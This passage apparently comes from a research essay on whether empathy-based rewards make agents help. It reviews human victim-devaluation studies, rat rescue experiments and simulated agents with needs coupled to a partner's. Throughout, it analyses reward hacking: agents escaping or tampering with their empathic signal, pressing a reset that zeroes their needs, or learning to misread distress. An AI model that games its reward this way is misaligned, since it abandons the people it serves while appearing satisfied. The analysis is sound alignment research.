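People who respond less to another's pain don't always help less. Zaki describes research in which doctors and nurses underestimated their patients' pain, and in which the brains of acupuncturists and surgeons responded less than usual to the sight of pain. In one experiment, the difference appeared about a tenth of a second after doctors saw a picture of someone pierced by a needle. Zaki suggests that feeling for every patient could make it exhausting or impossible to do tasks such as cutting with a scalpel. Training, pay and professional duty keep surgeons helping when they feel little, but a robot whose only reason to help was its own distress would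 have no reason left if that distress were dulled.

### Thinking less of the victim

In *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* (Lerner and Simmons, 1966), observers could neither leave nor help. These 72 female students at the University of Kentucky watched another student try to learn pairs of nonsense syllables while apparently receiving painful shocks for her mistakes. The learner was an actress and the ten-minute scene was a recording, though most observers believed it was live. The observers then rated her on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable, and the researchers subtracted the rating each observer had earlier given herself.

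Fourteen observers expected to watch a second session of shocks after rating the victim, while another 14 believed the experiment was over. Observers thought less of the victim when they expected to see her suffer again and could do nothing about it.

Lerner and Simmons explain this result by people's need to believe in a just world, where everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens that belief, and observers can protect it by deciding that she isn't a very good person. Zaki counts the experiment as evidence that people reinterpret suffering to avoid sharing the victim's pain. Both explanations predict that observers will think less of a victim whose suffering will continue.

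The distress and just-world explanations are easier to tell apart in the case of nine observers who saw the victim object to the shocks, then agree to them so that the observers could get their course credit. These observers believed the shocks were over, so they had no further suffering to dread, yet they devalued the victim more than any other group did. A wish to escape vicarious distress doesn't easily explain this. The just-world theory predicts it, because suffering for a generous act is an especially clear injustice. Guilt is another possibility, since the victim had suffered for the observers' benefit. With only nine observers, the result is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

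The experiment also included 25 observers who could vote in secret on what would happen to the victim next. Twenty-three voted to give her money for correct answers, and the other two voted for a session without shocks or rewards. Nearly everyone helped when it took only a vote, which suggests that observers who devalued the victim weren't indifferent to her from the start. Most of the distressed women who couldn't leave Elaine also chose to help her. People may be most likely to reinterpret suffering when they can't easily end it or get away from it.

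Later researchers disputed how far the finding generalizes. *Reactions to victims under conditions of situational detachment* argues that earlier experiments did not separate several influences on observers. It used written case files to keep observers at a distance from the victim's misfortune. *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (2019) distinguishes blaming a victim for what happened from having a low opinion of her character. It cites studies in which, when an innocent victim threatened people's belief in a just world, they showed subtle signs of a low opinion of her that questions about blame alone could miss.

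People can also help less when they reinterpret another's suffering. Zaki cites a 1977 experiment by Dale Miller in which people with a strong belief in a just world helped a family less when its suffering was persistent than when it was temporary. If this is typical, the belief reduces help most for people whose need lasts longest.

People may start to reinterpret someone's suffering before they meet the person. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes an experiment in which 173 people read about a man who had become homeless through either drug addiction or an illness he couldn't control. They expected to watch a video of him appealing for help. One of the researchers explained that people who think helping would be emotionally risky may deny that the man has much of a mental life, even if they don't want to harm him. In related work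 that Zaki reviews, people who expected empathy to be exhausting were more likely to deny that suffering people have complex inner states. Wanting to avoid a feeling can therefore change what people believe about someone, although Byrnes describes the brain as handling beliefs and desires separately, which should make this harder.

### Turning away before the feeling starts

These results are compatible with the escape experiments, in which 87 percent of concerned women took Elaine's shocks although they could leave, because the two kinds of experiment differ in when people learn what helping might involve. Elaine's observers had already seen her suffer when they learned that they could take her place. They had no warning that compassion might lead to electric shocks, so they had little reason to guard against it.

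Participants in *Empathy Avoidance* did have such a warning, as did the students who expected to donate to the children in Darfur. Batson's theory allows for both results because it doesn't predict that people will let themselves feel empathic concern.

The rate of helping can therefore be high among people who feel concern but low overall. Suppose 100 people know a patient is in distress behind a door. Sixty choose not to go in, and 36 of the 40 who go in help him. A researcher who counted only the people who went in would report that 90 percent helped, though only 36 of the original 100 did. An escape test for a robot could mislead in the same way if the tester always placed the robot in the patient's room. The tester would also have to record how often the robot went in when it could choose.

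The difference should matter more for an agent that meets the same situation repeatedly. A woman who took Elaine's shocks out of compassion might ask not to watch if the experimenters invited her back. Elaine's observers took part only once, so the escape experiments can't show whether people who help when someone's suffering first moves them later learn to avoid that feeling.

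## Experiments with rats that can help, escape or do neither

The women who watched Elaine decided only once, but a rat can face the same choice every day for weeks and learn from the results. Experiments on rats can therefore show whether an animal keeps helping once it has had time to find another way to relieve its own distress.

Rats seem to catch each other's distress. *Why help others?* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023) describes an experiment in which one rat received electric shocks and then returned to its cagemate. In most cases the cagemate's amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, became as active as the shocked rat's, although the cagemate had not been shocked.

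### Lowering a rat or stopping a noise

In 1962 Rice and Gainer hung a squealing rat in a harness and gave a second rat a bar that lowered the first. The second rat pressed the bar, which the researchers interpreted as altruism. A year later Lavery and Foley asked whether the wish to end any unpleasant noise could explain this. According to Chen and colleagues, rats also learn to press a bar that switches off a recording of a rat's screams.

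Switching off a recording silences the source without helping any animal. This result shows that quiet alone can reward a rat for pressing a bar, but not that Rice and Gainer's rats wanted only quiet, because a rat that wanted to help might not be able to tell a recording from a real animal. To separate the two motives, an experimenter needs a suffering animal that makes little noise, or a way for the observer to get away from that animal.

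### The trapped cagemate

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, used a quieter victim. Once a day for 12 days, they shut one rat in a narrow tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam around the tube. The free rat could release the other by pushing the tube's door hard enough to tip it over. If it hadn't done so by a set time, the experimenter opened the door halfway and either rat could open it the rest of the way. The researchers didn't count these assisted openings, which they added because some rats in preliminary tests had stopped trying after a few days of failure.

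The rats took about seven days on average to learn to open the door. By the end, 23 of 30 were opening it regularly, usually within minutes. Other rats encountered an empty tube, a tube with a toy rat inside, or an empty tube with a free cagemate behind a perforated screen. Only 5 of these 40 rats came to open the door regularly. The screen condition is useful because those rats also had a cagemate they couldn't reach, but it wasn't trapped.

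The rats appear to have opened the door deliberately. At first they tipped it in several ways and froze when it fell. Later they consistently pushed it up with their heads and no longer froze.

In another version, nine rats each had two tubes in the arena, one holding their cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, they opened both about equally quickly. Six control rats had an empty tube in place of the one with the cagemate, and they opened the chocolate tube much sooner than the empty one. Rats with a trapped cagemate also ate fewer of the chips, an average of 3.5 compared with 4.8 for the control rats, and the freed cagemate ate the rest.

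Chen and colleagues write that most rats freed the cagemate before going for the chocolate. The 2011 results don't support this, since the rats opened the two tubes at similar speeds. A rat could also open both tubes, so by freeing its cagemate it risked, at most, having to share the chocolate. The experiment shows that rats were about as eager to open one tube as the other, but it didn't measure how much food they would give up for a cagemate.

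Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues considered whether the free rats were trying to stop alarm calls, as Lavery and Foley might have suggested. They found alarm calls in about 15 percent of the recordings they sampled when a cagemate was trapped, and in 3 to 5 percent when the tube was empty or held a toy. They thought the calls were too rare to explain the rescues. But a trapped rat may also give off a smell or struggle visibly, and ending those signals could be rewarding too. The researchers concluded that the rats acted to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", which leaves open whether the rats had a self-relief reward or an other-state reward.

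### Company

Rats might also free a trapped cagemate because they want someone to play with. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues attached the tube to a second arena, so that opening the door released the trapped rat there, away from its rescuer. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate for almost a month, but eventually stopped when the tube was empty.

However, these nine had already spent 12 days releasing cagemates into their own arena. Alan Silberberg's group suspected that they still expected company, so in 2014 it began with rats that had never had this experience. According to Chen and colleagues, these rats took longer and longer to open the door when the freed rat came out elsewhere, but sped up once it could join them. They kept opening the door quickly after the researchers separated the two again. The rats in 2011 could therefore have kept up their apparently selfless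 rescues for a month because earlier rescues had been rewarded with company.

Silberberg's group also found that freed rats often stayed in the tube, which suggests that it wasn't always very unpleasant. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (2016) mentions that in a final control, the rats' attempts to open the door didn't diminish even though it never opened. Door openings also correlated with time spent near the tube, so some may have been accidents as a rat tried to get close to its cagemate.

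Nobuya Sato's group answered part of this objection in 2015 by making the victim's situation more clearly unpleasant. One rat was in a pool of water, and its cagemate could open a door to let it out onto dry ground. According to Discover's *Rats Forgo Treats to Rescue a Distressed Cage Mate*, nine out of ten helpers opened the door. When neither rat was wet, only one in eight did, although opening the door would have given the helper the same company. Rats that had been in the pool were quicker to help.

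This is hard to explain if rats want only company, but critics found that the water may also have attracted some of Sato's helpers. Chen and colleagues report that rats in a maze with a wet compartment at one end and a dry one at the other preferred the wet end, even after the experimenters removed the rats held in both compartments. The rescue has also been difficult to reproduce. In Bernal-Gamboa, Hernández and colleagues' *Helping Behavior in Rats May Be Facilitated by Social Learning*, no rat freed a soaked cagemate until the researchers added a training phase beforehand.

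The best evidence that rats don't help only for company is a 2020 experiment by Cox and Reichel, which Chen and colleagues also review. The soaked rat escaped to a separate dry compartment where its rescuer couldn't join it. Rats still learned to pull a chain to release it, and became faster with practice. They became slower when the wet compartment was empty or held a toy. But if they had to pull the chain ten times, they stopped helping unless they could meet the other rat afterward.

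Rats in this experiment made a small effort to help a cagemate they couldn't join and a larger effort to help one they could. The prospect of company seems to add to some other motive for helping, just as Batson and Shaw suggest that self-interest and concern can add together in people. That other motive might still be the rescuer's own relief, since the soaked rat presumably stops showing distress once it is dry.

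### A dark room to retreat to

*Helping Behavior in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) When an Escape Alternative Is Present* (Carvalheiro, Seara-Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to Batson's escape design. The researchers used the trapped-cagemate arena with adolescent rats and added a dark compartment. Rats dislike bright places, so an upset free rat had somewhere more comfortable to go. For a control group, the researchers kept the door to the dark compartment closed.

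Every free rat learned to release its cagemate except one, which was in the group that could escape. But rats that could escape took significantly longer to open the tube than rats that couldn't.

The two results favor different explanations. Nearly all the rats learned a difficult task in the bright arena, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted only relief and the dark room provided all of it. But these rats were slower, and an exit shouldn't delay an animal concerned only for its cagemate.

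The free rats could have opened the door so often for company, because the trapped rat, once released, came out into the same arena. They could also have stayed distressed in the dark compartment, which was next to the arena and may not have kept out a cagemate's smell or the sound of its struggling. The compartment was a less complete escape than the one Elaine's observers had, since the rats could come back at any time and the observers left for good.

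The delay is ambiguous too. A rat might enter the dark room to get away from its cagemate's distress, to get out of the light, or to explore, and any of these would leave less time for the tube. A control experiment could put chocolate in the tube instead of a rat. If the dark room delayed the rats just as much, the delay would have little to do with vicarious distress.

Carvalheiro and colleagues also found that the door opened sooner when both rats had explored more beforehand. How much the trapped rat struggled made no difference to how soon its cagemate released it. Chen and colleagues reported that free rats that moved back and forth more often between the light and dark areas, which the researchers took as a sign of low anxiety, were also better helpers. The result on struggling is a problem for the idea that rats open the door to relieve vicarious distress, since a rat that struggles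 more should distress its cagemate more and so give it more reason to act. It would be less of a problem if strong distress also made rats too frightened to approach the tube.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents*, varied both escape and company to try to separate their effects. They put a middle chamber between the trapped rat and the dark room. The free rat could open the trapped rat's tube by touching a sensor five times, and a second door determined whether the two could then join each other. The researchers had first taught every free rat to use the sensor by rewarding it with chocolate. This table gives the average time to open the tube over nine days of testing, with 14 free rats in each group. Rats that hadn't opened it after 15 minutes were counted as taking 900 seconds.

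| After opening, the free rat | No dark room | Dark room available |
|---|---|---|
| Can join the other rat | 62 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Cannot join it | 523 seconds | 406 seconds |

Being able to join the other rat made far more difference than the dark room did. The groups that could not do so also became slower over the days, while the others stayed fast.

The small delay in the top row is in the same direction as the one Carvalheiro and colleagues found, but it could easily be due to chance. In the bottom row, the dark room made rats faster instead. On the last day, 50 percent of the rats in this group failed to open the tube when they had a dark room, compared with 73 percent when they didn't. Han and colleagues think retreating to the dark relieved the rats' distress and allowed them to keep helping.

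If that were right, an exit could sometimes support helping by giving an overwhelmed animal a break. But these figures combine sessions with a trapped rat and sessions in which the tube was empty or held a toy, and the rats opened the tube slightly sooner when there was no rat inside. In a sample of videos from the sessions without a trapped rat, nearly 80 percent of the free rats climbed on a platform behind the tube or went into the tube. The rats may have opened the door to explore the chamber rather than to rescue another rat.

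Han and colleagues also point out that rats without the prospect of company spent four times as long in the dark before opening the tube, which they read as a sign of greater distress. But these rats took about five times as long to open the tube, so they don't seem to have spent a larger share of their time in the dark.

### Dulling the distress with a drug

In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) directly tested the effect of muting vicarious distress by giving free rats midazolam, a sedative that reduces anxiety. If this distress moves a rat to open the door, a calm rat should leave its cagemate in the tube.

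Some rats received a low dose of midazolam and others a high dose. Comparison groups received salt water, no injection, or nadolol, which blocks some of the body's stress responses without entering the brain. The researchers also tested whether rats on midazolam would open the tube for chocolate, in case the drug made them too sleepy or clumsy to open it. Each group with a trapped cagemate had 16 rats, and each group with chocolate had 8. The table shows the average number of days, out of 12, on which the rats opened the tube.

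| Treatment | Trapped cagemate | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 5.7 | Not tested |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | Not tested |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose almost stopped helping but still opened the tube for chocolate, so they were physically able to open it. Rats on the low dose made about as many rescues as rats given salt water. Nadolol didn't suppress helping either, so the high dose probably worked through the brain rather than by calming the body.

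The chocolate test doesn't rule out some loss of energy or attention in the drugged rats, because a stronger appetite could have made up for it. Rats given only salt water seldom opened the tube for chocolate, and the researchers note that midazolam can make food taste better.

The researchers also argue that the drug's effect is evidence against the company explanation, because a calm rat should still want to play. But they mention that drugs of this type can reduce the release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, so midazolam might have made the rats less interested in their cagemates for reasons unrelated to distress. As with the placebo painkillers given to people, the drug could also have dulled concern.

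Distress can also be too strong. In a separate experiment, 20 free rats each spent 40 minutes with a cagemate trapped in a tube that the researchers had taped shut. The researchers measured how much the stress hormone corticosterone rose in each free rat, then gave the rat 12 ordinary sessions. Rats with the largest rise were the slowest to help, and differences in the rise accounted for about half the variation in speed.

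Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that rats help most at a moderate level of stress. Their evidence comes from a drug that lowered anxiety and a hormone that rises with excitement of any kind, and no single experiment varied distress over the whole range. Still, the hormone result suggests that rats differ from the care robot in the worked example. A very distressed animal may be less able to act at all, whereas increasing the weight on the patient's distress could only give the robot more reason to end that distress.

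### Helpers and non-helpers

Even without drugs, many rats never learn to help. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* (2025) compared the rats that do with those that don't. Of 32 free rats with a trapped cagemate, 14 became regular openers and released the cagemate about ten times on average. The other 18 hardly ever did. Females were no more likely to help than males, with 6 of 16 females and 8 of 16 males becoming openers. In the 2011 experiment all six females had opened the door, which now looks like a result of the small sample.

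Pairs with a helper interacted more and had more activity of the oxytocin receptor gene in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. This fits both the view that rats release cagemates because they enjoy being with them and the view that rats care more about those they are attached to, as Batson and Shaw propose for people. It is also unclear whether these differences came before the helping or after it, since releasing a cagemate gives the two rats more time together.

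Another drug study, *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, “Ecstasy”) disrupts helping behaviour* (2026), complicates the link between sociability and helping. High doses of ecstasy, which people often take to feel closer to others, disrupted helping in male rats. The researchers suggest that the drug may have reduced the rats' anxiety, as midazolam does. They had earlier found that a high dose calms rats in a standard anxiety test while lower doses don't, but they haven't yet shown that this is why the rats stopped helping.

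Some newer work uses a victim that shows no distress. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2025 that mice respond helpfully to an anesthetized companion, and that researchers had traced some of the brain mechanisms involved. An anesthetized mouse doesn't call or struggle, so the helper can't be trying to silence it. But an unresponsive body might still disturb the helper, and waking the companion would end that distress too.

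### What a rescue teaches the rescuer

Like an artificial agent in training, these rats could learn from the results of their actions. Those in the dark-room experiment could try both the exit and the door over many sessions, and nearly all ended up opening the door.

The 2016 experiment directly tested whether releasing a cagemate acts as a reward. Rats might open the door more often over time just because they were getting used to the arena, so Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues compared them with simulated rats that opened the door at the same changing rates but learned nothing from the previous day's result. Real rats opened the door on consecutive days more often than the simulated rats did. Uninjected rats opened it again the next day after 78 of 81 openings, while rats on the high dose of midazolam did so after only 4 of 14, no better than chance.

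Something about releasing the cagemate was therefore rewarding, and the high dose seems to have removed that reward. Relief would explain this, because a rat that feels no distress gains no relief from opening the door. But the pair also stayed in the arena for the rest of the hour, so the reward may have been company. A free rat that opened the tube after 5 minutes got 55 minutes of company, while one that waited for the experimenter's help at 40 minutes got 20 at most. To distinguish relief from company, a researcher has to remove one possible reward at a time and see whether the behavior continues, and even then it may continue out of habit.

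To test for habit, Bernal-Gamboa (2019) trained one group of rats for a few sessions to release a cagemate, trained another group for much longer, and then gave both an empty tube. The rats with little training left it closed, but those with long training opened it even though there was no rat inside to help or keep them company. The rats in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) also kept opening an empty box after a series of trials with a trapped rat.

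Training doesn't always make rats treat a cagemate like an empty tube. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first taught rats to open the door with no cagemate inside. The rats later opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube, and their reason is unclear. But Bernal-Gamboa's result means an escape test given only after long training may measure little more than habit.

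## Simulated agents whose needs are tied to another's needs

Researchers can choose the reward for simulated agents, but not for rats. Yoshida and Man used this control to test whether seeing a partner's need is enough to make an agent help, or whether that need must also raise the agent's own drive.

### Eating the food or passing it on

Their simplest simulation imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent can eat food or pass it to a partner, which can't reach food itself and has no actions. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step when an agent gets no food, high energy has a 10 percent chance of turning low. Low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3 at low energy.

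The agent learned under four conditions, with 20 training runs of each:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts toward its own | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes, at half weight | Passed food often, without knowing when the partner was hungry |
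| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, at half weight | Passed food mainly when the partner was hungry |

These results follow closely from the reward. Eating guarantees that the agent's energy stays high, while passing food leaves a 10 percent chance that its energy will fall, so an agent without coupling does best never to share. With coupling, a hungry partner adds about 1.5 to the agent's drive. Passing food removes nearly all of that and raises the agent's own expected drive by only about 0.3, so a well-fed agent does better to share.

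Unsurprisingly, seeing the partner's need made no difference by itself, because the agent could not use that information to earn more reward. The simulation's main contribution is showing that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the sharing policy when the reward favors it.

The partner's hunger reduced the reward of the agent with affective empathy, but the agent's input didn't show when the partner was hungry. The agent therefore learned to pass food often enough that the partner seldom went without food. After training, such an agent is following a feeding schedule, so opening an exit at that point would test only its habits.

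### Carrying food to a partner

In the second simulation, the partner is stuck at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other. The agent can move left or right, pick up food, eat it or pass it. Energy is now a continuous quantity with a set point of 0, and the drive is the square of the energy level, so too much food is as bad as too little. Each step uses 0.003 units of energy and a meal restores 0.1, so the agent and the partner each need a meal about every 33 steps. A delivery and the walk back take 10 steps, and the agent's own meal takes 2, so the agent can keep both of them fed with time to spare.

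The third simulation puts two agents in an open field, where both can move, collect food, eat it, and pass it to each other when they are close enough. An agent with very low energy can't move until the other feeds it. Rare accidents can suddenly reduce either agent's energy to that level.

In both simulations, agents learned to help only when the partner's drive counted toward their own. The failure of agents without this link is more informative in the field simulation, where they had a selfish reason to help: a partner that survived could later rescue the agent that had fed it. The two agents also shared one learned network, so an agent that learned to rescue would have had a partner that did the same. But accidents had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening at each step, and the benefit may have come too rarely and too late for the agents to learn from it.

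*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) had already reported the same pattern in the same three environments. The 2025 paper extends that work, so the two aren't independent confirmations.

### Reading the partner's expression

In the simulations described so far, the program fed the partner's true energy into the agent's drive. The 2025 paper also tested agents that had to estimate the partner's energy. Each agent displays an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network computes from its energy. Both agents have the same network, as if they belonged to one species. Because the agent knows its own energy and expression, it can train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression and adds half of the resulting estimate of the partner's drive to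 its own drive.

The table gives the average episode length in the five-position world, in steps, with 95 percent confidence intervals. An episode ended when either agent's energy moved too far from the set point.

| Partner's drive counts | What the agent sees of the partner | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| No | Decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
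| Yes | Nothing | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Yes | Expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Yes | Decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An unfed partner that started at its set point would run out of energy after about 333 steps, so the agents in the first two rows seem to have let it starve. Training the decoder clearly helped agents that could also see something of the partner. For agents that saw nothing of the partner, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether training helped.

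Coupled agents kept the partner alive longer than uncoupled ones even with a random, untrained decoder. Yoshida and Man suspect this has to do with energy being continuous, and leave the explanation to further work. One possibility is that a random decoder's output still changes with the partner's expression, so in some runs the agent's drive may have happened to rise as the partner grew hungrier, which would fit the wide intervals.

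The decoder brings the design closer to a self-relief reward, because it makes the agent's drive depend on what the agent perceives. But the agent had little opportunity to exploit this, because it couldn't hide the partner's expression, and training adjusted the decoder only to reduce errors about the agent's own energy, not to earn reward.

If the reward also trained the decoder, the agent could learn to read every expression as an energy of 0, the set point. The partner's hunger would then add nothing to the agent's drive.

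Even without this, an agent might influence its decoder, because the decoder learns from the agent's own past states. An agent that always kept itself well fed would see few examples of its own hungry expression and might misread a starving partner. If that mistake kept its drive low, the agent would be rewarded for staying inexperienced with hunger. The long episodes with trained decoders suggest that this wasn't a serious problem here.

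### No way to cut the connection

In all three environments, no action the agent can take breaks the link between its drive and its partner's. In the last two, the agent can walk away, but its drive keeps responding to the partner. All the coupled agents were therefore in the same position as the women who had to keep watching Elaine, most of whom helped.

Suppose the agent in the first simulation had a third action that permanently removed the partner's drive from its own. Passing food to a hungry partner lowers the partner's contribution to the agent's drive from about 1.5 to 0.03, but only until the partner gets hungry again, which takes ten steps on average. The new action would lower that contribution to 0 permanently. Both actions take one step, so the agent would earn more reward from the new one. With only three actions to try, it would probably learn this quickly.

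Episodes also ended if the partner went hungry for too long, but this rule alone didn't lead agents to help. Agents without empathy trained under it and still didn't learn to. This fits the way a homeostatic reward works. The agent is rewarded only for reductions in drive, so near its set point it loses almost nothing when an episode ends early, unlike an agent in a game that rewards every step survived. The rule could still have made a difference to the coupled agents.

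*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) found the same contrast between seeing a partner's distress and being coupled to it in two tasks that continued after the partner's death. The agent plans its actions and doesn't learn. It chooses the sequence of actions that it predicts will leave it in the best internal state. In the simpler task, it passed its only piece of food to the partner when the partner's distress counted for 0.95 of its own, and ate it when the partner's distress didn't count. Passing the food left the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79 and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

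The agent switched from eating food to passing it at a weight of about 0.91. In the second task, where it had to carry food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough when both agents used little energy. When they used more, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue in the time available.

Sanyal also switched off the coupling by hand without changing the rest of the program, and the agent went back to eating the food. It also stopped helping when the coupling was given a false value for the partner's energy. Escape and input tampering would have the same effects, but the agent had no action for doing either. The experiment therefore shows how the agent would behave after an escape, but it didn't test whether the agent would choose to escape.

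### Other sources of an empathic signal

How an agent could escape a signal about someone else depends on where the signal comes from. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an early design in which a robot imagines changing places with a cat. The robot earns a point for every step it survives, and either could harm the other in a collision. The robot values the cat's position by its own standards and acts on a weighted average of that value and the value of its own position.

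Robots that gave more weight to the cat harmed it less often but took longer to learn to survive. The cat was the only danger and disappeared once harmed, so harming it made a selfish robot safer. Walking away from the cat didn't end the empathic signal, because the program constructed the swapped view even when the cat was out of sight.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its task from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and can smash vats on the way, some with a person trapped inside. It learns from entering vats itself how bad it is to be trapped. Its empathy reward is the value of the other person's situation if the agent acts, minus the value if it does nothing. Walking away leaves the person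 as badly off as doing nothing would, so it earns the agent no empathy reward.

This experiment also shows that behavior can easily look like concern. When the vat stood on the shortest route to the goal, an agent without the empathy reward freed the person in 98.7 percent of episodes late in training, because it smashed through the vat to get there. When the vat stood to one side, that agent never freed the person. An agent with the complete reward freed the person 99.8 percent of the time in both layouts.

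In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, the signal is the partner's expected payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, but if one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator therefore gives up 2 points so that its partner gains 3. This is worthwhile if the partner's payoff has a weight above 0.4 out of a total of 1 in what the agent values. When both agents gave their partner's payoff the same weight, they reached mutual cooperation in half their rounds at a weight of about 0.4.

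An agent that gave its partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating even though the partner gave the agent's payoff no weight, and it got 5 points less per round. It could have defected, but it couldn't leave the game or reduce the 0.6 weight. These agents have no distress to relieve, since the weight applies directly to the partner's payoff.

### Agents that relieve their own empathic pain

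Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built agents that are closer to the care robot. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, modeled their task on the rats with a trapped cagemate. The agent first learns about pain from its own injuries. When it hits a dangerous object, its movements reverse, so it goes left when it tries to go right. The agent registers this mismatch as pain and turns red. Because it can see its own color, it learns to connect red with pain.

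Later it sees another agent turn red on the far side of a wall, and its own pain neurons fire. If the first agent touches a switch, a passage opens, the other agent reaches safety and turns green, and the first agent's pain stops. This relief rewards the first agent, so it learns the way to the switch.

This reward depends almost entirely on the agent's own relief. The agent would earn as much as it does by helping if the other agent went out of sight or turned green while still hurt, but the task made neither possible. The task also gave the agent no other goal, so helping required little sacrifice.

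Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, added such a goal. Reaching it earned the agent 10 points and every step lost it 1, so a detour to help meant giving up points. The researchers also varied how strongly the agent's distress neurons fired. At 95 percent, the agent helped in every episode once training had settled. At 70 percent it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, and at 20 percent or less it never helped.

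The researchers varied the same setting that the care robot in the worked example could change for itself. Their result confirms that muting can end helping, though an agent with an other-state reward would also help less if its designer lowered the weight on the other's condition. They argue that the agent can relieve its distress only by helping, which is true in their environment but not guaranteed by the reward.

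Because these agents respond to displays of distress, a partner can fool them by faking it. In ten trials with a partner that often faked distress, the agent made 124 real rescues and 63 pointless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. The pointless rescues stopped when the agent also checked whether the partner's surroundings looked dangerous. But if the reward could influence that check, the agent might learn to dismiss real distress as fake.

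Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing escape from distress, using a game in which three agents could clear ten snowdrifts. Every agent gained 6 points for each drift cleared, but the one that cleared it lost 4 and showed distress. The most empathic agents cleared 8.5 drifts on average when they could see the whole eight-by-eight grid, but 6.8 when they could see only a three-by-three area.

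The agents' view was so narrow that one could have avoided the others' distress by keeping its distance. But the researchers counted cleared drifts and didn't track whether agents stayed apart, and the agents may instead have had trouble finding the snow. Clearing a drift also left an agent 2 points better off than if nobody had cleared it, so the work wasn't purely for others.

A search for an agent with coupled needs and an action for escaping the coupling found none. The table compares the designs.

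| Design | Source of the signal | Way to escape it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man, direct coupling | Partner's true energy | None |
| Yoshida and Man, decoder | Partner's expression, always visible | None among the actions |
| Sanyal | Partner's true energy | Only the experimenter can switch it off |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Imagined exchange of places | None, even out of sight |
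| Tong and colleagues | Other's position on a fully visible grid | None |
| *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* | Partner's expected payoff | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Partner's color | None in the task |
| Zhao and colleagues | Partner's visible distress | Possibly keeping away when the view is narrow |

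## Simulated agents that can reset their own needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents two ways to relieve their needs: making progress through a maze or pressing what amounts to a reset button. The agents with coupled needs had no escape like the reset button. Metoyer's setting was also simpler, since each agent was alone and had only its own needs to relieve.

The reset is like the dial that let the care robot turn down its distress. Using it is input tampering, because it changes the reward function's inputs but not the maze. These agents also earned a separate reward for finishing the maze, as if the care robot were rewarded for the patient's recovery as well as for its own relief.

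### Three needs and a reset

In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the maze. Reaching the goal at step *t* earns a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/640, so a quick solution earns almost 1, while running out of time earns nothing. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal and so has little to learn from, so designers often add rewards for other things along the way.

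Metoyer added three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each starts an episode at 0.5, grows by a small amount at every step, and stays between 0 and 1. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object removes the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door removes the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squares:

D = explore² + grasp² + open²

As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward at each step is the fall in this drive. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and picking up the key right away would lower it by 0.25.

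The maze software includes an action called "done" that normally does nothing. In some runs it set all three needs to 0, so an agent that took it on the first step immediately earned a reward of about 0.75.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. An agent starts out acting almost at random. PPO makes an action more likely when its result is better than expected, and limits how much the policy changes in each update. Each run lasted 2 million steps. A run counted as solved if the agent finished the maze in at least 90 percent of episodes during the last tenth of training.

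### The cap on relief

An agent can't earn more than 0.75 from relief in an episode. As with the care robot, the intermediate values of the drive cancel when the rewards are summed, so without discounting the total is the starting drive minus the final drive, and the final drive can't be negative. Discounting doesn't raise this limit.

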